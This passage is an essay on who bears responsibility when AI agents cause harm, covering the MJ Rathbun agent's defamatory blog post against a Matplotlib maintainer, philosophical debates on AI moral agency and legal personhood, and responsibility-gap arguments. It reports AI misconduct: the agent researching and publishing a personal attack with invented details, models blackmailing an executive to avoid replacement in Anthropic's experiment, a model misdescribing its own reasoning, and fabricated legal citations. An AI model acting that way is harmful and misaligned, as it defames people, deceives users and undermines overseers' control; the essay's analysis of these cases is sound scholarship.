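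Some operators do not accept that rules for bots apply to AI agents. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) records that people kept deploying agents on the chat network against its policies, and that several of them had sent emails suggesting they thought their software was exempt. Bots there may not join a channel without permission from the people who run it. Libera.Chat also assumes that a language model may at any time take any action its surrounding software allows. Basing the rule on what the software can do is useful because it leaves little room for arguing about whether the software is a "bot" or an "agent".

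### The Matplotlib dispute

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to speed up some of its code. Scott Shambaugh recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he rejected the change as a matter of routine, because the project requires a human who understands the change to be involved in any new code. The agent then published a blog post that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". It had searched his past contributions and the wider internet for material, and it presented invented details as fact.

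The post demanded that Matplotlib judge code on its merits, whether a human or an AI had written it. This is an appeal to the criterion of doing the same job, and it misjudges what the job was. The maintainers had reserved this task for beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer describing the problem and measuring the possible gain than he would have needed to fix it himself, because the aim was to teach a newcomer and bring them into the project. The agent could supply the code, but teaching it would not have given the project a new programmer. (The maintainers later decided that the gain was too fragile to be worth having from anyone.)

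Others interacted with the agent as an actor. It argued, apologised and won people over. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took its side.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the person who ran the agent came forward anonymously in mid-February. The operator's statement, which Shambaugh reproduces, describes a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's main instruction was to act as an autonomous scientific coder by finding bugs in science-related projects, fixing them and submitting the fixes. The operator also told it to look out for mentions of itself, respond to issues and blog frequently about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

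According to the statement, the operator did not order the attack or read it before it appeared, and afterwards told the agent only to act more professionally. One line reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Read literally, this is an admission, but it comes between two denials, so a "not" is probably missing.

The operator also released the agent's SOUL.md file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". Its instructions were not to back down when right and not to let humans or AI bully it. They did not include making personal attacks, and one was not to be "an asshole". The operator could not say when some of the most combative lines had appeared. The agent may have written them itself, since the file included an invitation for the agent to update it.

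Shambaugh considered three explanations:

| Explanation | His odds | Some of his evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction | 75% | It was active for 59 hours without a break, researched and wrote faster than a person could, and attacked nobody else |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could have sent messages during those 59 hours, and left the agent running for six days afterwards |
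| A person wrote it, or prompted a chatbot by hand, and posed as an agent | 5% | No such attack had happened before, and people had reportedly posed as agents on Moltbook |

The evidence against the third explanation is much better than the evidence that separates the other two. The speed and the 59-hour run suggest that software did the writing, but a person could have told the software to do it. The evidence that nobody did is largely the operator's word and the agent's comments that corrective guidance came only afterwards. The instructions are known only from the anonymous operator's post, and Shambaugh acknowledges that all of it, including the SOUL.md file, may be made up. His only activity logs cover what the agent did on GitHub, the site where programmers propose and discuss changes.

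Shambaugh could say who should answer for the agent without settling this question. He replied to it directly, asked it to respect the project's rules, and told it that whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its conduct. He wrote the reply mostly for future agents that might read the page, and a written request can change what such software does whether or not it holds a role. So he could address the agent as a participant and still hold a person responsible.

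Matplotlib's rules now explicitly distinguish between AI agents acting as contributors and people using AI as a tool. The *Contributing guide* bars agents from submitting code or commenting directly. It permits people to use AI for purposes such as understanding existing code, and makes them responsible for the result, as with any other tool. An earlier version of the rules warned people to be wary of posting AI-generated comments and to make sure they understood any change an AI had helped them write.

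The agent doesn't get a member's protections either. Matplotlib's *Community management guide* tells moderators to start with a warning when possible, then a temporary ban, then a permanent one, but it lets them ban an agent or bot immediately. This makes sense if the agent is somebody's equipment, though the operator loses a warning that might have led them to fix it. The greater danger is to people whom moderators mistake for software. A GitHub account can look the same whether a person or an agent is using it, so a newcomer who writes stiffly, or who used AI to translate a comment, could be banned without the warning intended for human users.

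## Deciding whether the AI system itself can be responsible

After attacking Scott Shambaugh in a blog post, the agent MJ Rathbun apologised. A person who apologises admits fault, but software can generate an apology even if it is incapable of fault. Before we look for the people responsible for an agent's act, we therefore need to ask whether the agent could deserve some of the blame. Whether anyone could sue the agent is a separate question, since people sue corporations without supposing that corporations have feelings.

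### What current agents show

Many philosophers expect a responsible person to have control and knowledge, and also to be able to respond to reasons, answer for what she did, and lose something she cares about if others punish her.

An agent has control in a thin sense whenever it picks one action out of several. MJ Rathbun had this kind of control if nobody told it to publish the attack, which Shambaugh thinks is likely. But it had little control over the personality that shaped its choices, because its operator could at any time rewrite the file that described that personality. People do not choose their upbringing either, so MJ Rathbun differs from them in degree, though the difference is large.

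The evidence on knowledge is better. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models access to email at a fictional company, where an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to expose the affair, and some first wrote that doing so would be unethical. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The scenario was contrived, but it suggests that what a model writes about its situation can be connected to what it does. Agents also present things they made up as fact, as MJ Rathbun did, so an investigator has to check what the agent had access to for each act.

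Carissa Véliz (2021) writes in *Moral zombies* that people can programme an algorithm but cannot persuade it with good reasons. This was a fair description of software that sorted job applications. It fits language models less well, because a sentence in plain English can change what they do. In Anthropic's experiment, telling the models not to blackmail anyone made them do it less often, though some still did. Responding to reasons also means ignoring bad ones, which an agent fails to do when it follows a stranger's hidden instruction.

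Agents readily explain their actions, but the explanations may be wrong. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. People also misreport why they acted, so this problem is not unique to machines. But answering for an act involves more than explaining it. Tom, the agent that wrote Wikipedia articles, promised to take responsibility for its sources, but nobody could have made it keep that promise.

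Agents do worst on the requirement that a responsible party can be sanctioned. Véliz argues that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because only a being that values freedom can lose anything by it. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* similarly reserves praise and punishment for conscious beings. The threat of replacement did affect the models in Anthropic's experiment, although it made them behave worse. Developers can also retrain a model or switch it off, but engineers do much the same to a faulty lift, and nobody regards that as deserved punishment.

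There is currently no good case for blaming an agent such as MJ Rathbun. It may have chosen the attack and had the information to see that doing so was wrong, but we have no reliable way to find out its real reasons, and we know of no penalty that would matter to it. Better systems could change this judgement, unless something about machines rules out responsibility altogether.

### Causing wrong without deserving blame

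Some philosophers would call the agent a moral agent anyway. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders separate being a source of good or evil from being responsible for it. A search-and-rescue dog, for example, can save a life without being morally responsible for anything. Floridi and Sanders define an agent as something that responds to its surroundings (interactivity), can change its state without an outside stimulus (autonomy), and can change the rules by which it does so (adaptability). It is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil, even if it has no feelings, free will or mental states. They call this "mind-less morality".

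When Floridi and Sanders call such an agent "accountable", they mean only that the good or evil came from it. This is much closer to causal responsibility than to a duty to explain oneself.

They judge an agent good if all its actions respect a threshold and evil if any of them violates it. The coffee-machine shop could set a threshold of no forbidden refunds. Its agent would have failed on Monday, and the shop could have withdrawn it without first deciding who was at fault.

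Véliz replies that calling something a moral agent already makes it a target for praise and blame, so a category of moral agents whom nobody may blame makes no sense. This dispute is partly about a word. The shop can withdraw a faulty agent whether or not anyone calls it a moral agent, but the label does harm if it leads people to stop asking who left the refund setting switched off.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) applies Floridi and Sanders's own method to argue against them. They hold that whether something counts as an agent depends on the level at which we describe it. A user may see a program that makes choices, but its designer can see the table of rules that produces them. If the program cannot modify the table, the designer is fully responsible for what it does. Even if the program could rewrite the whole table, the designer would still have a strong share of responsibility.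 Today's agents fall between these cases, since many can edit their own instructions and memory but usually not the model that processes them.

### What a machine might lack

In *Computer systems*, Johnson gives five conditions for behaviour to count as action. The agent must have mental states, including an intention to act. There must be an outward event, the mental states must cause that event, the event must have an effect, and the effect must fall on someone who can be helped or harmed. Johnson thinks computers plausibly meet every condition except the first.

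Johnson compares two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Each has a gun within reach. John picks his up and shoots, while Jack never forms the intention to shoot. Johnson attributes the difference to their freedom. A program that learns better ways of breaking into computers does not have this freedom, because it learns as its designers set it up to learn. If the designers cannot predict what it will do, they and its users are taking a risk.

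But Johnson admits that human freedom is "somewhat mysterious", and that we have no way of knowing whether a computer's unpredictability is like ours in the way that matters. This gives us reason to doubt that computers can be moral agents, but it doesn't show that they never can be, as she concludes. Many philosophers also believe that people can be responsible even if earlier causes fully determine their choices. If they are right, a machine would not need the mysterious kind of freedom to be responsible. Her point about risk holds either way, and it applies to whoever releases an agent they cannot predict.

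According to Véliz, machines are not moral agents because they lack feeling. She imagines a "moral zombie", which behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing. It would stop treading on your foot if you told it that it hurt, but it would not understand what was bad about pain. She argues that moral agents act for moral reasons, which requires them to value things, and that a being that feels nothing cannot value anything. She offers psychopaths as evidence that intelligence is not enough for moral agency, since they can discuss moral arguments but lack guilt and sympathy.

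Psychopaths are an awkward example, because courts generally do hold them responsible for their crimes. Véliz also expects algorithms to follow crude substitutes for morality, such as a rule against making people cry, which would go wrong when a child needs a vaccination. Current language models handle that exception easily without anyone having written it down. Still, better behaviour cannot refute her view, because a moral zombie would behave perfectly. For the same reason, an investigator who can observe only an agent's behaviour cannot tell whether it meets her condition, which is the main difficulty with her view. She puts the burden of proof on those who think algorithms are sentient. This is a reasonable default, but it doesn't rule out a future system meeting the condition.

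She also argues, on practical grounds, that blaming algorithms would let the people behind them escape responsibility. It might, but that does not affect whether an algorithm deserves blame. Blaming one party also need not reduce the blame on another, since two people who plan a robbery together can both be fully to blame for it.

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Radha Sarma (2026) sets consciousness aside and argues from how developers train language models. People rank possible answers, a second model learns to turn the rankings into a single score, and training adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. Sarma thinks that a system governed by norms must refuse to trade away some boundaries for any gain, and must be able to stop when it is about to cross one. With a single score, anything can be traded for enough of something else. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system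 will give it up to earn 101 points for pleasing the user.

One of Sarma's examples is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. When they asked it whether the cases were real, its reply was yes. On Sarma's account, the system was working normally when it produced this likely and agreeable text, and nothing in it could make it stop for lack of evidence.

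The proof covers only systems in which every step maximises a score. Training maximises a score, but a trained language model does not normally calculate its reward as it writes. It runs the network that training produced. Sarma makes the same distinction for people: evolution selected our ancestors for reproductive success, but we act on the dispositions it left us and do not constantly maximise our number of descendants. If this distinction exempts people from the argument, it may also exempt trained networks.

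Experiments can then test whether a particular model has any boundary it will not trade away. Users can often talk models out of their refusals, which is some evidence that the models have no such boundary. But people also abandon principles under pressure, and Sarma treats this as a failure to use a capacity they still have. Sarma also concedes that no outside observation can prove that the capacity is present, even in a person. Similar failures therefore do not seem to prove that a machine lacks it.

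### The comparison with corporations

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, Christian List (2021) thinks suitable AI systems could be held responsible in the same way we already hold corporations responsible, which are also non-human agents. The systems would need to make moral judgements and act on them, have the relevant information, and control what they do. He argues that a system's actions do not automatically belong to the people who built it, just as parents are not normally responsible for what their adult children do.

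List does not claim that existing systems qualify. He proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its developers have made it a moral agent in this sense, or if someone has agreed to take on the liability.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that this could keep out a medical system that makes better diagnoses than doctors but is not a moral agent. It also notes that a company consists of people, some of whom have agreed to answer for it. List himself acknowledges that humans make up a company but only cause an AI system to exist. This difference matters for blame because a company's directors can understand criticism of the company, feel ashamed and change its policies. The precedent of companies therefore shows that a responsible party need not be a single human being, but not that it could exist without any people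 in it.

### Legal personhood

A legal person is anything the law allows to hold rights or duties in its own name, for example by owning property or appearing in court. Corporations are legal persons without being conscious, so a legislature could make an AI system a legal person without settling any of the disputes about minds. It would instead have to decide whether doing so would be useful.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually creating a special legal status for robots. The most sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. More than 150 experts in AI, law and other fields objected in an open letter in 2018. They wrote that the idea was based on an overestimate of what robots could do, and that the legal model used for companies did not fit robots, because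 a company has people who represent and direct it. The Commission did not take up the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament stated that AI systems have no legal personality.

In *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argue that the law should not make robots legal persons, although it could, since legal personhood is a human invention. They warn that people could use robots to shield themselves from liability, and that anyone a robot wronged might have no effective remedy against it.

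Joel Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, defend a more flexible version in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. An AI system could be sued, for instance, without having a vote or a claim to welfare. They point to New Zealand, which made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. The law recognised the river as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to look after it.

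The American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny personhood to AI and to parts of the natural environment. Utah's law also covers the weather and astronomical objects. Such laws prevent courts from experimenting with AI personhood, but they also rule out a limited version in which an AI system would have duties and no rights.

According to Catholic World News, Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists in October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. Giving them a legal status with duties but no rights would answer only the part of this moral objection that concerns rights, because people could still shift blame onto the system.

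### Suing an agent that owns nothing

Suppose the law made the coffee-machine shop's agent a legal person, solely liable for its own promises, and the shop gave it no money. If the agent wrongly promised a customer a 600-euro refund, the customer would win in court but collect nothing. The shop would keep whatever the agent had earned for it.

Something similar has happened without AI. In 1985 the International Tin Council, a legal person that a group of governments had set up to support the price of tin, ran out of money with debts of hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989 Britain's highest court held that the member states were not liable for these debts, and the creditors later settled for a fraction of what they had claimed.

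Leibo and colleagues suggest requiring agents to have registered capital or insurance. They model the capital requirement on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner gave a slave to do business with, which also capped the owner's liability. This cap is the arrangement's weakness. If the shop's agent had 10,000 euros and wrongly promised 600 euros to each of 100 customers, they would get 100 euros each, and the shop would owe them nothing more. Required capital therefore protects victims only if the regulator sets it high enough to cover the worst likely harm, including harm from the same mistake repeated many times.

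Insurance can cover larger losses, and if insurers charge more for riskier agents, owners have a reason to fix them. But the shop would pay the premiums. Many countries require drivers to have insurance without making their cars legal persons. When an agent has a known owner, compulsory insurance can cover losses and encourage safer agents without personhood, which would add the risk of shielding the owner from liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* proposes a no-fault scheme for medical AI, which would compensate patients without finding anyone liable. This doesn't require personhood either, although a scheme that charged every developer the same would do little to reward careful ones.

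The better argument for personhood concerns agents with no identifiable owner. Leibo and colleagues imagine one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. They compare it to a ship, which a court can arrest and sell to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Arrest works well for ships because they are valuable and hard to replace, but an agent could evade it by copying itself and obtaining new credentials.

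One proposal is to make registration a condition of doing business for AI agents. An agent might have to put up money that it would forfeit for misconduct, and the companies that run the large models could refuse to serve any agent that was unregistered or under sanction. Those companies would then do most of the enforcing. They have names, addresses and assets, so a legislature could give them the same duties without making the agent a legal person. An agent that ran on a freely downloadable model could avoid those companies, though it would probably still need someone to host it and handle its payments. If the agent had money in an account, a court would need the power to seize that money, and courts in many countries can already seize property whose owner they cannot find.

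## Finding the responsible people when no one controlled the outcome

If an AI agent cannot deserve blame, then either people are to blame for what it does or nobody is. Finding the right person is easy when somebody ordered the act or ignored a warning, as the coffee-machine shop's manager did. It is much harder when everyone was careful and the agent did something none of them expected. Some philosophers think such cases leave a responsibility gap, in which blame seems called for but nobody meets the conditions for bearing it. Others reply that a responsible person can be found, or that we can accept not having one.

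### Matthias's argument from learning machines

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives.
2. An ordinary machine's operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by setting out what the machine will do. The operator answers for a machine that works as specified, and the manufacturer for one that does not.
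3. A machine that learns while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither of them can predict what it will do.
4. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it works too fast or has information they lack.
5. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible, and blaming somebody anyway would be unjust.

Matthias illustrates the second step with a candle. If it burns normally and sets fire to the house, the person using it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. An elevator that learns to adapt to the traffic in an office tower does not fit this pattern. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay, because the elevator had changed its own settings. The delay is not a sign of bad workmanship either, since a machine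 that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

People can be to blame for harm they could not predict in detail. A farmer who leaves a gate open cannot know which cow will wander onto the road, or when, but he can foresee that one might. The elevator's manufacturer could likewise foresee occasional long waits and set a limit on them. Matthias dismisses statistical foresight because it does not guarantee against errors, but we do not normally require a guarantee before holding someone responsible. He also allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevator without proper warnings, though he treats that as a separate point.

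This leaves a narrower class of cases, in which a careful person could not have foreseen even the kind of harm, or had taken every reasonable precaution against it. Matthias describes one. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. We would call this an accident and not look for a culprit. To show that a learning machine creates a gap and not just more accidents, Matthias would also have to explain why somebody ought to be answerable.

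### Sparrow's argument about weapons

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes trial. Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because killing people when no one will answer for it treats them like vermin.

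Sparrow then considers who could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets, and they designed it to make choices they would not predict. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending it out, but did not control its choice of target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless unless it could suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical because it would be unfair either to the victims or to an officer who took the blame.

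One of Sparrow's comparisons counts against Matthias. An officer who fires long-range artillery cannot predict where every shell will land, but is still responsible for the people the shells kill. Sparrow concedes that the same could be true of an officer who uses an AI weapon that is merely unpredictable. His argument therefore depends on the weapon being autonomous in a stronger sense, with ends of its own, and on the premise that nobody else can be responsible for what such an agent does.

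That premise is false of people. Someone who hires a killer is responsible for the murder, although the killer chose to commit it. This shows that an agent's own choice need not cancel anyone else's responsibility, but it does not prove Sparrow's officer guilty, because she did not want the soldiers dead. Her responsibility depends on what she could have foreseen and prevented.

Sparrow also compares these weapons with child soldiers, who make choices without being fully responsible for them. He thinks nobody is in control when child armies fight, but we still blame the adults who use them. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children under 15 and using them in combat. The conviction did not hold him responsible for each thing the children did. Similarly, a person can be to blame for deploying an AI system without being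 to blame for everything it does.

### Many hands

Responsibility can also be hard to assign when many people share it. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to decisions that it is difficult to say who is responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its software contained errors, its makers had relied on that software for safety checks that earlier models performed with hardware, and its error messages gave hospital staff very little information.

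Suppose five of the coffee-machine shop's employees each notice an odd reply in the agent's logs, and each assumes that somebody else will report it. This is a problem of many hands, in which all five are slightly at fault. The shop could prevent it by giving one of them the job of reporting problems. Now suppose the logs looked normal and everyone had tested the agent properly. This is a responsibility gap, because no one was at fault, and no one would have been even if duties had been divided more clearly.

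AI agents can involve more people in an outcome by hiring them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where agents hire people for errands. One agent advertised for somebody to meet its user at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. An agent could also split a crime into errands that look just as innocent, and the people who run them might not know they are helping with a crime. If the user ordered the crime, he is to blame, but it is difficult to trace it back to him. If he asked for something legal and the agent arranged a crime without being told to, there may be nobody to blame.

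An unidentified culprit also does not create a responsibility gap. MJ Rathbun's operator has stayed anonymous, which makes the operator harder to hold to account but does not reduce whatever blame they deserve.

### Four gaps to check for

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think Matthias and Sparrow concentrated on only one kind of gap, in culpability. They distinguish it from three others, which gives an investigator four things to check:

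| Gap | Question to ask | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Is anyone to blame, given what they intended, knew and controlled? | An automated car crashes in a way that nobody could individually have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Can the people involved explain their actions to those affected? | A doctor cannot tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis that relied on an AI system |
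| Public accountability | If a public body used the system, can it justify the decision to a forum that may question it? | Private contractors cannot or will not say why their software made mistakes in allocating welfare benefits |
| Active responsibility | Did the people who built and used the system recognise their duty to prevent harm, and were they able and motivated to fulfil it? | A manager at a technology company sincerely believes that her users' privacy is not her concern |

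Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use "gap" broadly. They count the problem of many hands among the causes of culpability gaps, and point out that an ordinary bureaucracy can produce one without machine learning. This broad use is reasonable if the aim is to find where an organisation is failing its victims. But not every gap they list is an excuse, as the refund case shows.

The manager knew her duty but did nothing when she saw the false promise in Monday's log. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count such weak motivation as a gap in active responsibility, but it also makes her culpable. If she had tested the agent thoroughly and found no problem, there would be no gap in active responsibility, but there might be one in culpability. She could tell the customer what she had tested, but probably not why the agent made the promise, so moral accountability would be partly missing. Public accountability does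 not apply because the shop is private.

The checklist also helps in choosing a remedy. Software that made the agent's reasoning easier to follow might let the manager give the customer a better explanation, but it would not make anyone culpable. Training staff to recognise their duties could prevent future false promises, though it would not help explain this one.

### Doubts about whether gaps exist or matter

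Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Danaher (2022) summarises the reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible, so there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target for blame, then there is no fitting target and it is a mistake to demand one, so there is no gap in this case either.

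Tigard's point that there is no fitting target for blame is a good answer to someone who insists on a culprit for every accident. It is less convincing against Sparrow, whose reason for demanding a responsible person does not depend on whether one exists. When soldiers are killed while surrendering, their families can reasonably ask who will answer for it. If nobody can, Sparrow would say that the army should not have used the weapon, and Tigard's point does not refute that.

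Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is more optimistic and questions whether gaps would be a serious problem if they did occur. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller made a similar argument in 2016, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and we accept this as long as the engineers took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would treat AI the same way, if its makers keep the risk of failure as low as technology allows and limit the risk to each person.

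Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that we know far less about what counts as reasonable care with AI than with bridges. This objection is serious for now, but would weaken if engineers and regulators agreed on standards. Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, argues against Königs that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. Champagne may be right about the term, but Königs could reply by calling the acceptable cases "blameless harms".

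In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue that either the harm is blameless or the blame belongs indirectly to designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who made the machine what it is. They think the real problem is control, because a machine ought to keep its risks at a morally acceptable level. This is probably the most useful approach for most commercial uses, since a customer who was promised a refund mainly needs the money, and the next customer needs a better agent. It is less satisfying in war, where victims may be owed an answer by a person even if every engineer was careful.

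### Responsibility of those who give the orders

Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues that commanders have some control over whether autonomous weapons do harm, because they decide whether to send the weapon, where, and with what orders. Danaher reports a related argument by Sven Nyholm that people can be responsible for machines they supervise and direct, just as they can for human subordinates, even if they do not control the immediate cause of the harm.

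Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, apply similar reasoning to a software agent that deletes a company's live systems. People chose the agent's permissions, designed its training and authorised its use. Calling the deletion "autonomous behaviour" distracts from all three decisions. This correction is useful because every deployed agent has a history of such decisions that an investigator can examine. But making one of these decisions does not by itself put someone at fault. The person who granted the permissions may have had good reasons and taken sensible precautions.

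Ezio Di Nucci goes further, claiming that someone who delegates a decision to a machine loses no responsibility for the result. His argument, as Danaher presents it, starts with hospital managers who let a machine decide how much to spend on each treatment. They would have been responsible if they had made the allocation themselves, and Di Nucci sees no reason why using a machine should change that. Danaher replies that choosing to delegate and making the allocation are different acts, and that one can be blameless when the other is not. He seems right about this. If the managers picked a well-tested machine for good reasons, any blame they deserve would be for something other than drawing up a bad budget by hand. They would still owe patients an explanation of why they trusted the machine.

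### Taking responsibility without fault

People often take responsibility for things that are not their fault. If a small child throws a ball through a neighbour's window, a decent parent apologises and pays for the glass, even if supervision could not have prevented it. Trystan Goetze (2022) argues that the makers of an autonomous system should similarly take responsibility for the harm it does, even when they were not at fault, because they are "morally entangled" with it.

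This would give victims somebody to turn to, which the search for a culprit may not. But AI agents have many makers. MJ Rathbun's include the developers of its language model, the contributors to OpenClaw and the operator who wrote its instructions. If everyone who contributed is entangled, the problem of many hands returns, with dozens of people each answerable for a small part. A volunteer who fixed one bug in OpenClaw also seems a poor choice to answer for a blog post. Entanglement works best where one party has a close and continuing relationship with the system, as a parent has with a child. For an agent, that party will often be its operator rather than its original maker.

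Kiener (2022) asks whether people can close a responsibility gap by choosing to take responsibility. The answer depends on the kind of responsibility. If a director announces that she will answer for whatever her company's AI agents do, she then owes people explanations and has committed to putting things right. The announcement doesn't make her culpable, just as confessing doesn't make an innocent person guilty. An organisation that appoints somebody to answer for an AI system should therefore make clear that it is assigning a duty to explain and put things right. Otherwise the appointee may be blamed for something that was her superiors' fault or nobody's.

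### Gaps worth having

Danaher thinks that some responsibility gaps are good for us. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which people have conflicting obligations and will wrong somebody whatever they do, like a doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it. People can pretend that the choice was not tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it themselves and live with the guilt. Passing it on moves the distress to another person, unless the recipient is a machine that feels none. But using a machine brings relief only if we do not trace the choice back to somebody and blame them.

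Danaher attaches strict conditions to delegating a choice to a machine. The choice must be truly tragic, people should decide openly whether to delegate it, and the system must be reliable and take account of the competing obligations. Insurance funds could compensate anyone who suffers unexpected harm. But the argument may relieve fewer people of these choices than he hopes. He discusses the objection that programming a machine to make them can force people to state precisely a trade-off that a doctor could have left vague. The designer would then face the tragic choice instead of the doctor, and for every future patient at once.

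Organisations could also abuse the idea by describing an ordinary business decision as a tragic one. Danaher mentions the accusation that Facebook did something similar when it blamed the complexity of its algorithms for helping advertisers target antisemites. His argument does not apply to the coffee-machine shop, because deciding whether to refund a used machine is not a tragic choice.

### The Accountability Horizon theorem

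Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove mathematically when a responsibility gap is unavoidable. They represent people and AI agents as a network, with an arrow wherever one member's output influences another. Their theorem concerns loops of influence that contain at least one person and one AI agent, and outcomes that only members of the loop can affect. In their medical example, a diagnostic model informs a treatment model, which advises a doctor, whose updates go back to the diagnostic model.

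Each AI agent has two autonomy scores, each from 0 to 1. Its executive autonomy is the probability that it does something its supervisor would not approve. Its epistemic autonomy is the fraction of the uncertainty about its beliefs that would remain if we knew its supervisor's beliefs. Its compound autonomy is the product of the two. Let *A* be the lowest compound autonomy among the AI agents in such loops, and *n* the number of members in the smallest loop. For a given outcome, let *r*ᵢ be member *i*'s share of the responsibility, and *f*ᵢ the probability of the outcome given what *i* did and knew.

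Tibebu and Shemtaga set four requirements for a fair allocation:

- **Attributability:** *r*ᵢ is above zero only if *i*'s action affected the probability of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability:** *r*ᵢ ≤ *f*ᵢ, so nobody's share exceeds their foresight.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches some fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

They also assume that each AI agent acts partly as its supervisor would and partly on private information, that members can foresee to some degree exactly the outcomes they can affect, and that feedback around a loop settles into a single stable result.

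The main step in the proof is the claim that *f*ᵢ ≤ 1 − *A* for every member of the loop, because nobody can see far into the thinking of a highly autonomous agent. The rest is arithmetic. If no share can exceed 1 − *A*, then

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ ≤ *n*(1 − *A*).

Completeness requires the shares of responsibility to add up to 1. They can add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*), so this is impossible when *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, a threshold Tibebu and Shemtaga call the Accountability Horizon. For a loop of three members, the threshold is about 0.67. In the medical example, *A* is 0.175, so the shares can add up to as much as 2.475 and completeness is possible. In an invented trading system, *A* is 0.621 and the maximum is 1.137. If *A* rises to 0.7, the maximum falls to 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

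The claim about foresight cannot be right as it stands. Suppose that *A* is 0.7 and that a loop has two possible outcomes, harm and no harm. The claim would limit the probability of each outcome to 0.3, but the two probabilities must add up to 1. The same contradiction arises whenever *A* is above 0.5. Since the horizon is never lower than 0.5, the proof fails for two outcomes in every case where the theorem is supposed to apply.

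The mistake is to treat ignorance of an agent's thinking as if it made the outcome improbable. The manager of a reckless sales agent may not know what it will say next but still be almost sure it will mislead somebody. A formula in the appendix includes the outcome's ordinary probability, but the final limit omits it. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran the model on 3,000 simulated groups, but they acknowledge that this tests only its internal consistency.

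It is still true that some responsibility will be left over if each person's share has a limit and the limits add up to less than 1. An organisation that accepted all four requirements could be in that position, but organisations have good reasons to refuse some of them.

The limit on foresight is the easiest to reject. A driver who races past a school for fun may have only a 1% chance of hitting a child, but if he does hit one, he is more than 1% responsible, because his responsibility depends on whether he was justified in taking the risk. Completeness is also doubtful, because partners in a wrong can each be fully to blame, and an accident may be nobody's fault. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend completeness by citing the legal rule that each of several wrongdoers can be liable for the whole of an indivisible harm, but under that rule the shares would add up to more than 1.

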